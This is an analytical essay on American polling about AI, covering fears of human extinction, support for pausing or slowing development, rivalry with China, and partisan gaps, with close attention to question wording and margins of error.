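Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of surveys on AI from 2014 to 2023 and could classify the samples in 112 studies. Of those, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% used online samples without any quotas or adjustments. Compared with most of these studies, the Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls provide unusually good evidence about who worries about AI, though their questions are vague about what that worry means.

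### What survives a change of wording

Roser compared five recent surveys to test whether the wording of a question determines what Americans seem to think of AI. The surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all used probability samples. Roser excluded opt-in polls, so the Politico poll would probably not have qualified. The comparison covers general attitudes, such as whether people think AI does more harm than good.

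The share of people with a positive view varied widely between surveys. In June 2026, Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, while 52% were more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 55% said it would do more harm. Offering a middle answer seems to reduce the positive share more than the negative share. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, which is Roser's main conclusion.

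That conclusion is less certain for other years and samples. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% about equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and only 19% an even balance. Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm than Monmouth did, so people with a slight preference didn't have to choose the middle. Monmouth also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", a phrase that may bring hostile robots to mind.

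The article mentions extinction only briefly, when it cites Quinnipiac's 73%. Roser describes this as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac asked about concern. Some of the 25% who were unconcerned may also believe there is a small risk, so the share who see any risk could be higher than 73%. The equivalent figure from the Politico poll, which did ask about risk, is the 78% who saw at least some.

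Roser's test gives mixed results for polls on extinction. More people are alarmed than calm in the Politico poll, even with "moderate" counted as neutral, and in Quinnipiac's poll, by 73% to 25%. But this isn't true of Rethink Priorities' poll, where most people thought extinction was not at all likely or only slightly likely, even within fifty years. AI has advanced for three and a half years since that poll, and there may be fewer sceptics now. But until pollsters again ask about extinction within a set period, we can't safely say that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity in their lifetimes.

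### Which changes are real

A poll question can show a trend only if the pollster repeats it in nearly the same words. Dreksler and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no survey series tracking American attitudes to AI over time, and called for more such tracking. They also predicted that concern would rise as people heard more about AI and felt its effects.

Monmouth's repeated question shows a rise of 11 points between 2015 and 2023. The published margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, which give a margin of about 6.5 points on the change. The 2015 figure seems to leave out the effect of weighting, so the true margin on the change may be nearer 8 points, which is still smaller than the rise.

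The rise in worry was also confined to the threat to human existence. Over the same eight years, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%. But people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so greater awareness alone does not explain the rise.

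For later years, the best repeated questions are about AI in general. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do "more harm than good" in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then fell to 53% in September. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of Americans who were more concerned than excited to those who were more excited than concerned rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Pew treats these results as one trend, although, as Roser notes, it introduced the question a little differently in 2021.

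YouGov has asked its question about the end of humanity more than once. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern grew strongly among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

Public First's 2023 and September 2026 polls of Americans asked about AI in different ways, so their results of 28% and 63% don't show that fear of AI more than doubled. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2023, 28% saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown in human civilisation within fifty years. That question, which the firm also put to Britons that year, had respondents pick from a list of dangers, and AI had the lowest share in both countries. The 2026 question had respondents rate AI on a full scale, so even someone who put AI last among the dangers could answer "moderate".

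### Rise, peak or product of the scale

The 63% figure reflects the answer scale more than the events of September 2026. Politico could have reported 37% or 78% from the same answers by choosing a different cutoff. A question asked the same week but with a ten-year deadline would probably have produced a much lower figure.

There has probably been some real increase as well, and the Yahoo/YouGov poll helps set an upper limit on its size. Anyone who thinks AI will likely destroy humanity someday should also see at least a moderate risk that it could. If the 53% who thought so in October 2025 were consistent, at least 53% of Americans would have chosen "moderate" or higher on Public First's scale. The rise over the following eleven months would be at most about 10 points, give or take 4 for sampling error. It could also be zero, because many people may have seen a moderate risk in 2025 without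 thinking destruction likely. By the same reasoning, YouGov's 44% implies a rise of at most 19 points since the spring of 2023.

It is harder to say how much of the increase came in September itself. The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do harm in their daily lives had already risen by March and did not rise further. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll of 18–21 September that asked how serious the risks of AI are. Both results can be right, since news about rogue AI agents may make a catastrophe seem more plausible without changing what people expect from AI in their daily lives.

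Nothing so far shows that 63% was a peak. Public First's September figure is a single reading, and showing a peak would require a later, lower result on the same question. Quinnipiac found at least as much concern in a random sample two weeks later, which is evidence against the Politico result reflecting a panic that faded within days.

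## Where Trump voters and Harris voters agree and differ

If Americans have become more worried since 2023 that AI will end humanity, the left and the right may not have changed equally. The mid-September 2026 Politico poll grouped respondents by whom they said they voted for in the 2024 presidential election. Most Donald Trump voters and most Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

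| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Destruction "almost certain" | Same as Trump voters | Same as Harris voters | About 0 |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Continue development | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

According to Landymore, Trump voters and Harris voters differ slightly in their concern about the risk and more on whether to pause AI.

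Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to answer "almost certain", so the 10-point gap on risk comes from the milder answers. If about 17% of each group chose "almost certain", then 53% of Harris voters and 43% of Trump voters chose "significant" or "moderate". Careless respondents may partly explain why equal shares chose "almost certain". People who click the most dramatic answer without reading are probably about equally common in both groups, which would hide a difference among those who meant it.

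Fewer Trump voters than Harris voters want a pause (44% compared with 58%), probably in part because fewer of them see at least a moderate risk (60% compared with 70%). If everyone who wants a pause also sees at least a moderate risk, then 73% of the worried Trump voters want a pause, compared with 83% of the worried Harris voters. If the rate were 83% in both groups, about 50% of all Trump voters would want a pause. On these assumptions, about 8 points of the 14-point gap arise because fewer Trump voters see the risk, and about 6 because those who do see it are less willing to stop. This split is rough, since some people surely want a pause for other reasons, such as their jobs. Goddard quotes a likely reason for the 6 points, which is that Trump's voters in particular also want to keep a lead over other countries, including China.

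### Why 2024 vote is not the same as party

Landymore describes the gap on pausing as a difference across party lines, but a person's 2024 vote may not match the party they identify with now. Some lifelong Democrats voted for Trump, and some people who voted for Trump have since stopped calling themselves Republicans. Others misremember or misreport their vote, often saying they voted for the winner.

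In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 394 respondents had voted for Harris, 368 for Trump and 245 for neither. The sample included 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents. Since only 245 respondents backed neither candidate, at least 60 of the independents must have voted for Trump or Harris.

The number of independents also depends on how a pollster treats people who lean towards a party. AP-NORC counts them as supporters of that party, which left only 516 of its 2,596 respondents (20%) as independents in April 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 30% were independents. YouGov (2025) weights its samples separately by vote and by party identification. Its targets were 48% Harris and 50% Trump among voters, but only 31% Democratic and 32% Republican by party. A comparison by vote therefore covers nearly everyone who voted,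 while a comparison of Democrats with Republicans can leave out more than a third of the public.

On the other hand, a comparison by vote leaves out everyone who stayed at home in 2024. The national results of the Politico poll give a rough idea of what these people think. About 77 million Americans voted for Trump and 75 million for Harris, in each case a little under 30% of adults. A representative sample of 2,064 would contain nearly 600 of each, leaving about 860 people who voted for someone else or did not vote. For the national totals to come out at 63%, 48% and 31%, this remaining group must have answered roughly as follows:

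- 60% saw at least a moderate risk.
- 44% wanted a pause.
- 27% wanted development to continue.

They seem to have been as worried and as willing to pause as Trump voters. But about 29% of them chose neither main answer on pausing, around twice the share among Harris voters (14%) or Trump voters (16%), so their lower support for continuing reflects indecision more than opposition.

### Whether the two camps are "similar"

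News reports of the poll give no group sizes, so any test has to assume them. With about 600 respondents in each camp, the margin of error on the gap between the camps is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For 70% and 60%, the margin is 5.4 points. The gap of 10 points is well outside it. The gaps on pausing and continuing, at 14 and 12 points, also exceed their margins of 5.6 and 5.3.

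Weighting widens all of these margins. AP-NORC published a margin of 4.3 points for its 882 Republicans in April, where the simple formula gives 3.3, and 3.8 points for its 1,198 Democrats, where the formula gives 2.8. These imply design effects of about 1.7 and 1.8. With a design effect of 1.8, the margin on the Politico poll's 10-point gap grows from 5.4 to 7.2 points, which is still smaller than the gap. The gap would fall within the margin only if each group had fewer than about 310 respondents, which is very unlikely in a sample of 2,064.

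Trump voters and Harris voters answered differently, and the true gap between them on risk is probably between 3 and 17 points. Calling the variation slight would be justified only if the gap is near the low end of that range.

The comparison between the two questions is weaker. Landymore saw more divergence on pausing than on risk, but the gaps differ by only 4 points. Unless people's answers to the two questions were very closely correlated, the margin of error on that difference is more than 5 points even before accounting for weighting, so a second sample could easily have shown equal gaps.

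Trump voters' own opinion on pausing is also uncertain. They chose a pause over continuing by 44% to 40%, and the margin on a lead within one group is

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n),

where p and q are the shares for the two answers. This margin is larger than the one for a single share, because a respondent who switches from one answer to the other changes the lead by two people. With 600 Trump voters it comes to 7.3 points, or 9.8 after the same allowance for weighting. The 4-point lead is well within it. To make a lead that small stand out from chance after weighting, Public First would have needed about 3,600 Trump voters, far more people than it interviewed altogether.

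The best single guess is that Trump voters narrowly preferred a pause. Without other information, the result makes it about 80% likely that a pause was the more popular answer among Trump voters as a whole. But it can't support a headline that Trump's supporters want to stop AI development, and neither answer had a majority among them. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points, far beyond any plausible margin of error.

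### How concern has changed since 2023

The Politico poll measured Trump voters and Harris voters only once, so it cannot show whether their views have been diverging. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. YouGov groups respondents by whether they call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative.

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov reports that by September 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, leaving conservatives 17 points less concerned than liberals.

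YouGov asked the question at least twice in 2023. Its large survey of 3 April found 46% concerned and 40% not concerned. Its survey of 1,989 adults on 20 November found 43% concerned and 47% not concerned. The 2023 figures by ideology probably come from the November survey, since its national total of 43% concerned lies between them.

The change among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each survey had only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, with a design effect of 1.8, the margin of error on the liberals' 19-point rise would be about 10.5 points. The gap between the two groups shifted by 20 points, from 3 points more concern among conservatives to 17 points more among liberals, and the margin of error on that shift would be about 15 points. The conservatives' one-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance, and the 3-point gap in 2023 is too small to show that conservatives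 were more worried then.

National concern appears to have fallen after April 2023 and then partly recovered. In late 2024, 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The wording closely matches YouGov's question, so the survey probably belongs to the same series. If so, concern had fallen by about 10 points since April 2023. By June 2025 it was back up to 43%, according to a secondhand summary of YouGov's survey. Concern among liberals, which has risen overall since 2023, may therefore also have fallen at first and then risen more steeply.

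Several other surveys help to date the split between left and right, though none of them asked the same question.

Clearer Thinking, a website that studies reasoning and decision-making, analysed data from October 2025 on 16 worries about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the traits in its model together explained only 8% of the differences between people. Overall concern covers worries of every kind, so the analysis could have missed a political gap on extinction alone.

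In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That 9-point gap suggests that the two groups' views had begun to diverge before the resignations and essays of September.

General feelings about AI barely changed in the meantime. In 2024, 54% of Americans felt cautious about AI, 49% concerned and 40% sceptical (YouGov, 2024). When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 54% felt cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical. Either liberals' worry about extinction rose mostly after that spring, or it rose without changing how they felt about AI in general.

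If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would lift the national figure by about 5 points. Conservatives added nothing, so any national increase beyond that since 2023 must have come from moderates and people who don't place themselves on the liberal-conservative scale.

### Safety and innovation

Democrats and Republicans agree much more closely when pollsters ask what should come first in AI. The clearest example from the same week is *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll that asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether they prioritised safety or innovation more.

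| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80% | 77% | 73% | 76% |
| Innovation | 10% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Not sure | 11% | 14% | 10% | 11% |

The poll's published margin of error is 4.0 points. If it included about as many Democrats and Republicans as the AI Policy Institute's June sample, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 8 points, so the 7-point gap on safety could be due to chance.

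The published results name no sponsor, and a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to release. One clue is that the method note closely resembles those for the AI Policy Institute's June poll and for FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll for the Future of Life Institute. All three polls drew about 1,000 likely voters from web panels and used attention checks in the weighting. Both organisations favour stricter control of advanced AI. The same polling firm may have conducted all three polls, but that would not identify the September poll's client.

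The question's wording favours safety. Almost nobody objects to safety in the abstract, and respondents could choose it without having to accept drawbacks such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

Other pollsters have found similar agreement using different questions, so an advocacy group's influence is a poor explanation for it. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans said protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

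In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Among Democrats, 88% said yes, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants to keep the United States ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question covered both safety and data security, so some people may have been thinking of data security problems such as stolen passwords.

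Supporters of both parties also agree on regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which doesn't share the institute's stake in the result, surveyed a random sample of Americans and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. These answers don't show that people in both parties fear extinction, since someone can want rules to prevent fraud or job losses.

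### Majorities on both sides, and a widening gap

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that people in both parties worry about AI. YouGov's headline is that liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity. Both can be true, because the first describes current opinion and the second describes a change over time. The gap between left and right also varies widely by question.

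| Poll | Date | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| Gallup | 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% of Democrats | 79% of Republicans | 9 |
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
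| Fox News, in Balara | May 2026 | Protecting the public before innovation | 83% of Democrats | 77% of Republicans | 6 |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Safety before innovation | 80% of Democrats | 73% of Republicans | 7 |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
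| YouGov | September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the only one in the table with results from both 2023 and 2026, so only it can show that the gap between the sides has widened. Each of the other rows shows the gap at a single point in time.

The Politico poll is stronger evidence that concern is common among both Trump and Harris voters, but even that depends on the wording. A majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, while a minority of conservatives said they were concerned. The results differ partly because not all Trump voters are conservatives, and partly because one question was about risk and the other about concern.

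The 17-point gap by ideology and the 10-point gap by vote do not contradict each other, and may even reflect the same state of opinion, because each candidate also won many moderates. If 60% of Harris's voters were liberals, 60% of Trump's were conservatives, and the moderates in both camps thought alike, a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives would shrink to 60% of 17, or about 10 points, between the two sets of voters. The real proportions will differ, and the two questions are not the same.

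The largest gap in the table is from YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, in which Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, with independents in between at 45%. This is the only row that counts just the strongest answer on a scale. It leaves out Republicans who saw a somewhat serious risk, so the gap in overall concern may be smaller. Strong concern doesn't always divide this way, though, since those who told Public First that destruction was almost certain were evenly split between Trump and Harris voters. YouGov's question also covered every risk from AI, including threats to jobs, and Democrats may feel more strongly about some of those.

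These gaps are all small compared with ordinary partisan divisions, and by that standard the two sides still broadly agree about AI. In *Trump and AI*, for example, 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's performance as president, a gap of 73 points.

Trump himself may be one reason the gap widened. The Express Tribune notes that he has downplayed fears about AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that he has opposed slowing its development because China might gain an advantage. But conservatives' concern stayed at its 2023 level, when it should have fallen if they were simply following him. Alarming news may have raised everyone's concern, while Trump's reassurance cancelled out the increase among conservatives.

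Liberals may instead have become more worried because they distrust the president. A Democrat was president when YouGov polled people in 2023. By September 2026, 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and 63% thought he put innovation before safety. A danger can seem greater when people doubt the government will deal with it. If this explains much of the rise, liberals' concern should drop under a president they trust, even if the technology keeps advancing.

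Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 37 points below his overall approval among them. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure.

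## Pausing, slowing down and competing with China

Public First also asked the Politico poll's respondents whether AI development should pause or continue. The Express Tribune reports that 48% said AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and 21% chose neither.

The pause led by 17 points. The margin of error on that lead is 3.8 points, or about 5 after allowing for weighting, so chance does not explain it. A pause had the support of 48% of all respondents and 61% of those who picked a side (48 divided by 79), so whether it had a majority depends on whether the undecided are counted.

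Adults' views on the risk only partly matched their views on a pause. At least 15% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not choose a pause (63 minus 48). At least 11% chose a pause without rating the risk as significant or higher (48 minus 37). At least 9% wanted development to continue but did not call the risk very small or absent (31 minus 22).

### A reason attached to each answer

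The pause answer combined a judgement (AI is already good enough), a policy (stop for now) and a purpose (reduce risks), and a respondent could accept one part and reject another. Someone who finds today's chatbots unreliable would hesitate to call them good enough, even if they thought the next models looked dangerous. "Risks" is also a broad word, so someone worried about jobs rather than extinction could sincerely choose a pause to reduce them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

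Attaching reasons also makes the question easier for people who have never thought about the subject, because they can pick whichever sentence sounds more sensible. Public First gave a reason for each side, which is fairer than giving a reason for only one, but the two may not have been equally persuasive. "Good enough" makes a pause sound like a small sacrifice, since people would keep every tool they already use, while "significant benefits" is vaguer.

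If Public First had named more concrete benefits, more people might have chosen the alternative to a pause. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. But naming extinction as one of the risks could have made the pause more attractive.

Landymore paraphrases the pause answer as saying that AI is now "advanced enough" to pause. That sounds more like a warning than the poll's "good enough", which suggests satisfaction with existing AI. Some of the 48% may simply have felt that they did not need anything better.

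As the news reports describe them, the answer options did not specify how long a pause would last, what would end it, or whether it would bind only American companies or everyone. They also did not include slowing down, although The Express Tribune introduces the result as support for slowing AI development. This omission matters because Amodei's essay had just called for slower progress rather than a halt. Respondents who agreed with him had to overstate their view by choosing a pause, understate it by choosing to continue, or choose neither.

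### "Temporary", and a condition for ending the pause

A pause had looked much more popular a year earlier. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025, in which 67% favoured a pause (36% strongly and 31% somewhat) and 16% opposed it. The question described a proposal by some experts for a "temporary pause" on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place.

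Among people with an opinion, that is 80% support, compared with 61% in the Politico poll. The difference in dates is a poor explanation for the gap, because alarm about AI has probably risen since 2025, which should have made the later figure higher. Undecided respondents also explain little of the gap, because their share was similar in the Verasight survey (17%) and the Politico poll (21%).

Verasight's question differed from Public First's in at least five ways that could each raise support:

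- It called the pause temporary.
- It named a condition for ending it.
- It covered only AI more capable than humans at most tasks.
- It credited the idea to experts.
- It asked people to support or oppose one policy, with no argument for the other side.

The Future of Life Institute's survey helps separate some of these. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That is close to Verasight's 67%, though the reported label for the institute's policy does not include the word "temporary". The condition for ending the pause was also much harder to meet. Congress could pass stronger regulations in one session, but nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a pause on those terms might never end.

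If people weighed such conditions carefully, the stricter one should have reduced support more. Perhaps respondents want to hear that a pause has some purpose and some end, and don't think much about when it would end. Or the results may be similar mostly because both pollsters asked people to judge a pause by itself. The comparison is imperfect because Bryson Gillette's respondents had already read long descriptions of advanced AI and rated a list of its dangers, including human extinction. That would tend to raise support for a pause and could have hidden the effect of the stricter condition.

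Some people in the same survey seem to approve of whatever policy a pollster puts in front of them. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Low scorers ranked an immediate pause second among the policies offered, higher than the public as a whole did. But 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group, and some may have agreed with both.

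The survey gives better evidence on which AI systems people want to hold back, because it asked the same respondents about two kinds. For AI that matches human experts, 56% thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. For AI that far exceeds the best humans, the figure rose to 64%, including 30% who would never allow it. Verasight asked about the more powerful kind, while Public First's answers referred to AI development in general, which many people take to mean slightly better chatbots.

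### When slowing down is an answer

CBS News reported in a headline that Americans in its September poll want to slow AI development but not stop it. The public seems to have rejected a pause in that poll but preferred one in the Politico poll.

One likely reason is that a slower pace is an obvious compromise, which people with mixed feelings will often take if a pollster offers it. Another is that "stop" sounds permanent, whereas people can support a pause and expect work to resume. The CBS result therefore suggests that some of Public First's 48% would have accepted a slower pace, but it does not show that the 48% figure was wrong.

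AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Fortune reports that 27% thought the pace was about right. The published margin of error was 2.9 points.

If the 48% who wanted a pause in the Politico poll all belonged to the 64% who thought AI was developing too fast in the other poll, about 16% of adults wanted slower development but didn't choose a pause. The 35% who found the pace right or too slow nearly match the 31% who wanted development to continue. On this rough reckoning, most of the 21% who chose neither answer would have wanted AI to develop more slowly. The two polls had different samples and were more than a week apart, so this is only a plausible way to fit them together.

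People who say AI is developing "too fast" don't necessarily support a policy to slow it down. They can also think that the government would make things worse by interfering. Democrats and Republicans differ on this question more than one might expect from their agreement on safety. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points, compared with 14 points between Harris and Trump voters on a pause.

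Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of 1,502 registered voters in another September poll said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than AP-NORC found. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York in which the AI industry campaigned against him. Bores had more reason than AP-NORC to welcome a high number, so the sponsor's interest does not explain the lower one. A gap of this size could come from differences between registered voters and adults in general, or from small changes in the answer options.

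### If slowing down means falling behind

Public First asked the same respondents a harder question, whether it would be acceptable to slow down and "potentially fall behind" other countries to reduce the risk. Goddard quotes Politico's conclusion that people were split, but his report gives no percentages, exact wording or breakdown by 2024 vote. The "they" in Politico's sentence could mean everyone in the poll or only the 63% who saw a real possibility of destruction. A split within that 63% would be the more striking result.

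Secondary accounts disagree about whether the figure of 40% of Trump voters comes from the question about a pause or the one about falling behind China. It comes from the pause question. Landymore reports it as the share of Trump voters who wanted to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, and The Express Tribune gives the same reason for the answer that 31% of all adults chose. The share of Trump voters unwilling to fall behind China could be quite different.

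The split on falling behind is consistent with the 17-point lead for a pause. The pause answer did not say who would stop, and a person may want every country to pause but still oppose a slowdown that only American companies observe. Amodei's plan addresses a similar worry in its third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments. The pause answer also mentioned only benefits, while the question about falling behind included a drawback.

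Other pollsters have mentioned foreign competition in different ways. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid. The question's wording made China a reason to hurry without stating that careful development meant losing, so respondents could choose it and still hope to stay ahead.

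The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said this might give China the lead. Swartz contrasts this with the argument by President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks that regulation puts the American lead at risk. Voters may agree that the risk exists and still think regulation is worth it.

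The best clue to how the prospect of China taking the lead affects support for limiting AI comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. In 2024 it found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The prospect of China becoming the world leader could reduce support for limits, but rapid development remained a minority position. Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%) favoured limits at similar rates. Two years later the parties were much further apart on whether AI is developing too fast, though that was a different question.

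So support for caution seems to fall when pollsters tell respondents that it could give a named rival the lead. The size of the drop probably also depends on the policy. A majority in the Change Research poll still supported stricter regulation, while Politico's respondents were split on an outright slowdown. This may be because regulation sounds compatible with winning and a slowdown doesn't.

### How much people care about the lead

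Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted development as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. At least 59% must therefore have both thought the lead important and wanted to keep the rules (79 plus 80 minus 100).

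Gallup did not make respondents choose. Its question gave each option a drawback, but the drawback of keeping rules was slower development, which is hardly a drawback to the many people who think AI is moving too fast. Respondents' support for rules also did not rest on a belief that the United States had a secure lead. Only 12% thought the country was moving ahead of others, while 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind, and the rest were unsure.

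Support for leading China in AI is also weaker than the 79% suggests. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government's AI policy to promote competition with China, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. Fortune quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who did not see why Americans had to do something just because China was doing it.

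Bryson Gillette's respondents also ranked competition low. Sixty percent said competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but five of the seven benefits listed scored higher, including economic growth (70%) and wider access to education and healthcare (75%). Competition is the argument Washington uses most against slowing down, and the public finds it less persuasive than most of the others, though a majority still accepts it.

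Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call being the AI leader important (54% to 34%). Both figures are far below Gallup's 79%. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that far in both parties within about a year, so the pollsters probably asked about importance differently. The 20-point gap between the parties fits Politico's report that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

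### A pause, or rules and a speed limit

The table lists the results by date. The fourth column gives the cautious answer, and the last column gives the main opposing answer where one is available.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Cautious answer | Share | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | America's New Majority Project | Americans | Limit rapid development | 66% | 19% |
| 2025 | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
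| July–August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters | – |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | – |
| December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters | Careful development | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
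| April 2026 | Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if China may take the lead | A majority | – |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults | Pause, because AI is good enough | 48% | 31% |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Slow development but do not stop it | Preferred to stopping | – |
| September 2026 | Registered voters' poll, in Gold | 1,502 registered voters | AI is moving too fast | Half | – |
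| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 8% |

Someone who thinks the public wants a pause can point out that a pause has beaten the alternative in every poll question that offered both. It led by 17 points in the Politico poll, where the alternative came with a reason to support it, and by 51 points in Verasight's survey, where it did not. Very few Americans want to go faster. Only 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, and 9% told Gallup that they wanted speed at the expense of rules. A pause was also far more popular than continuing when the subject was most in the news, and people had probably heard the arguments on both sides by then.

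The reply is that people want AI regulated and slowed down, and choose "pause" when a poll offers nothing closer to their view. A pause fell short of a majority in the Politico poll, and CBS News found that people preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Support is highest for rules. Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Gallup's polling, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations.

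These numbers make the reply look somewhat stronger than it is. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that Gallup did not explore which rules Americans had in mind, so comparing 86% for standards with 48% for a pause mostly means comparing a question that is easy to agree with and one that is harder.

Bryson Gillette's survey allows a fairer test, because the same people rated each policy separately on the same scale. Slow, heavily regulated development had the most support, followed by pharmaceutical-style regulation and then software-style regulation. An immediate pause was not in the top three. That supports the reply, but the pause was only about 10 points behind heavy regulation, and more than a third of adults must have supported both, so many people did not see them as rival policies. The pause did best, relative to the other policies, among people who had used AI tools no more than once or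 twice and would therefore lose least from it.

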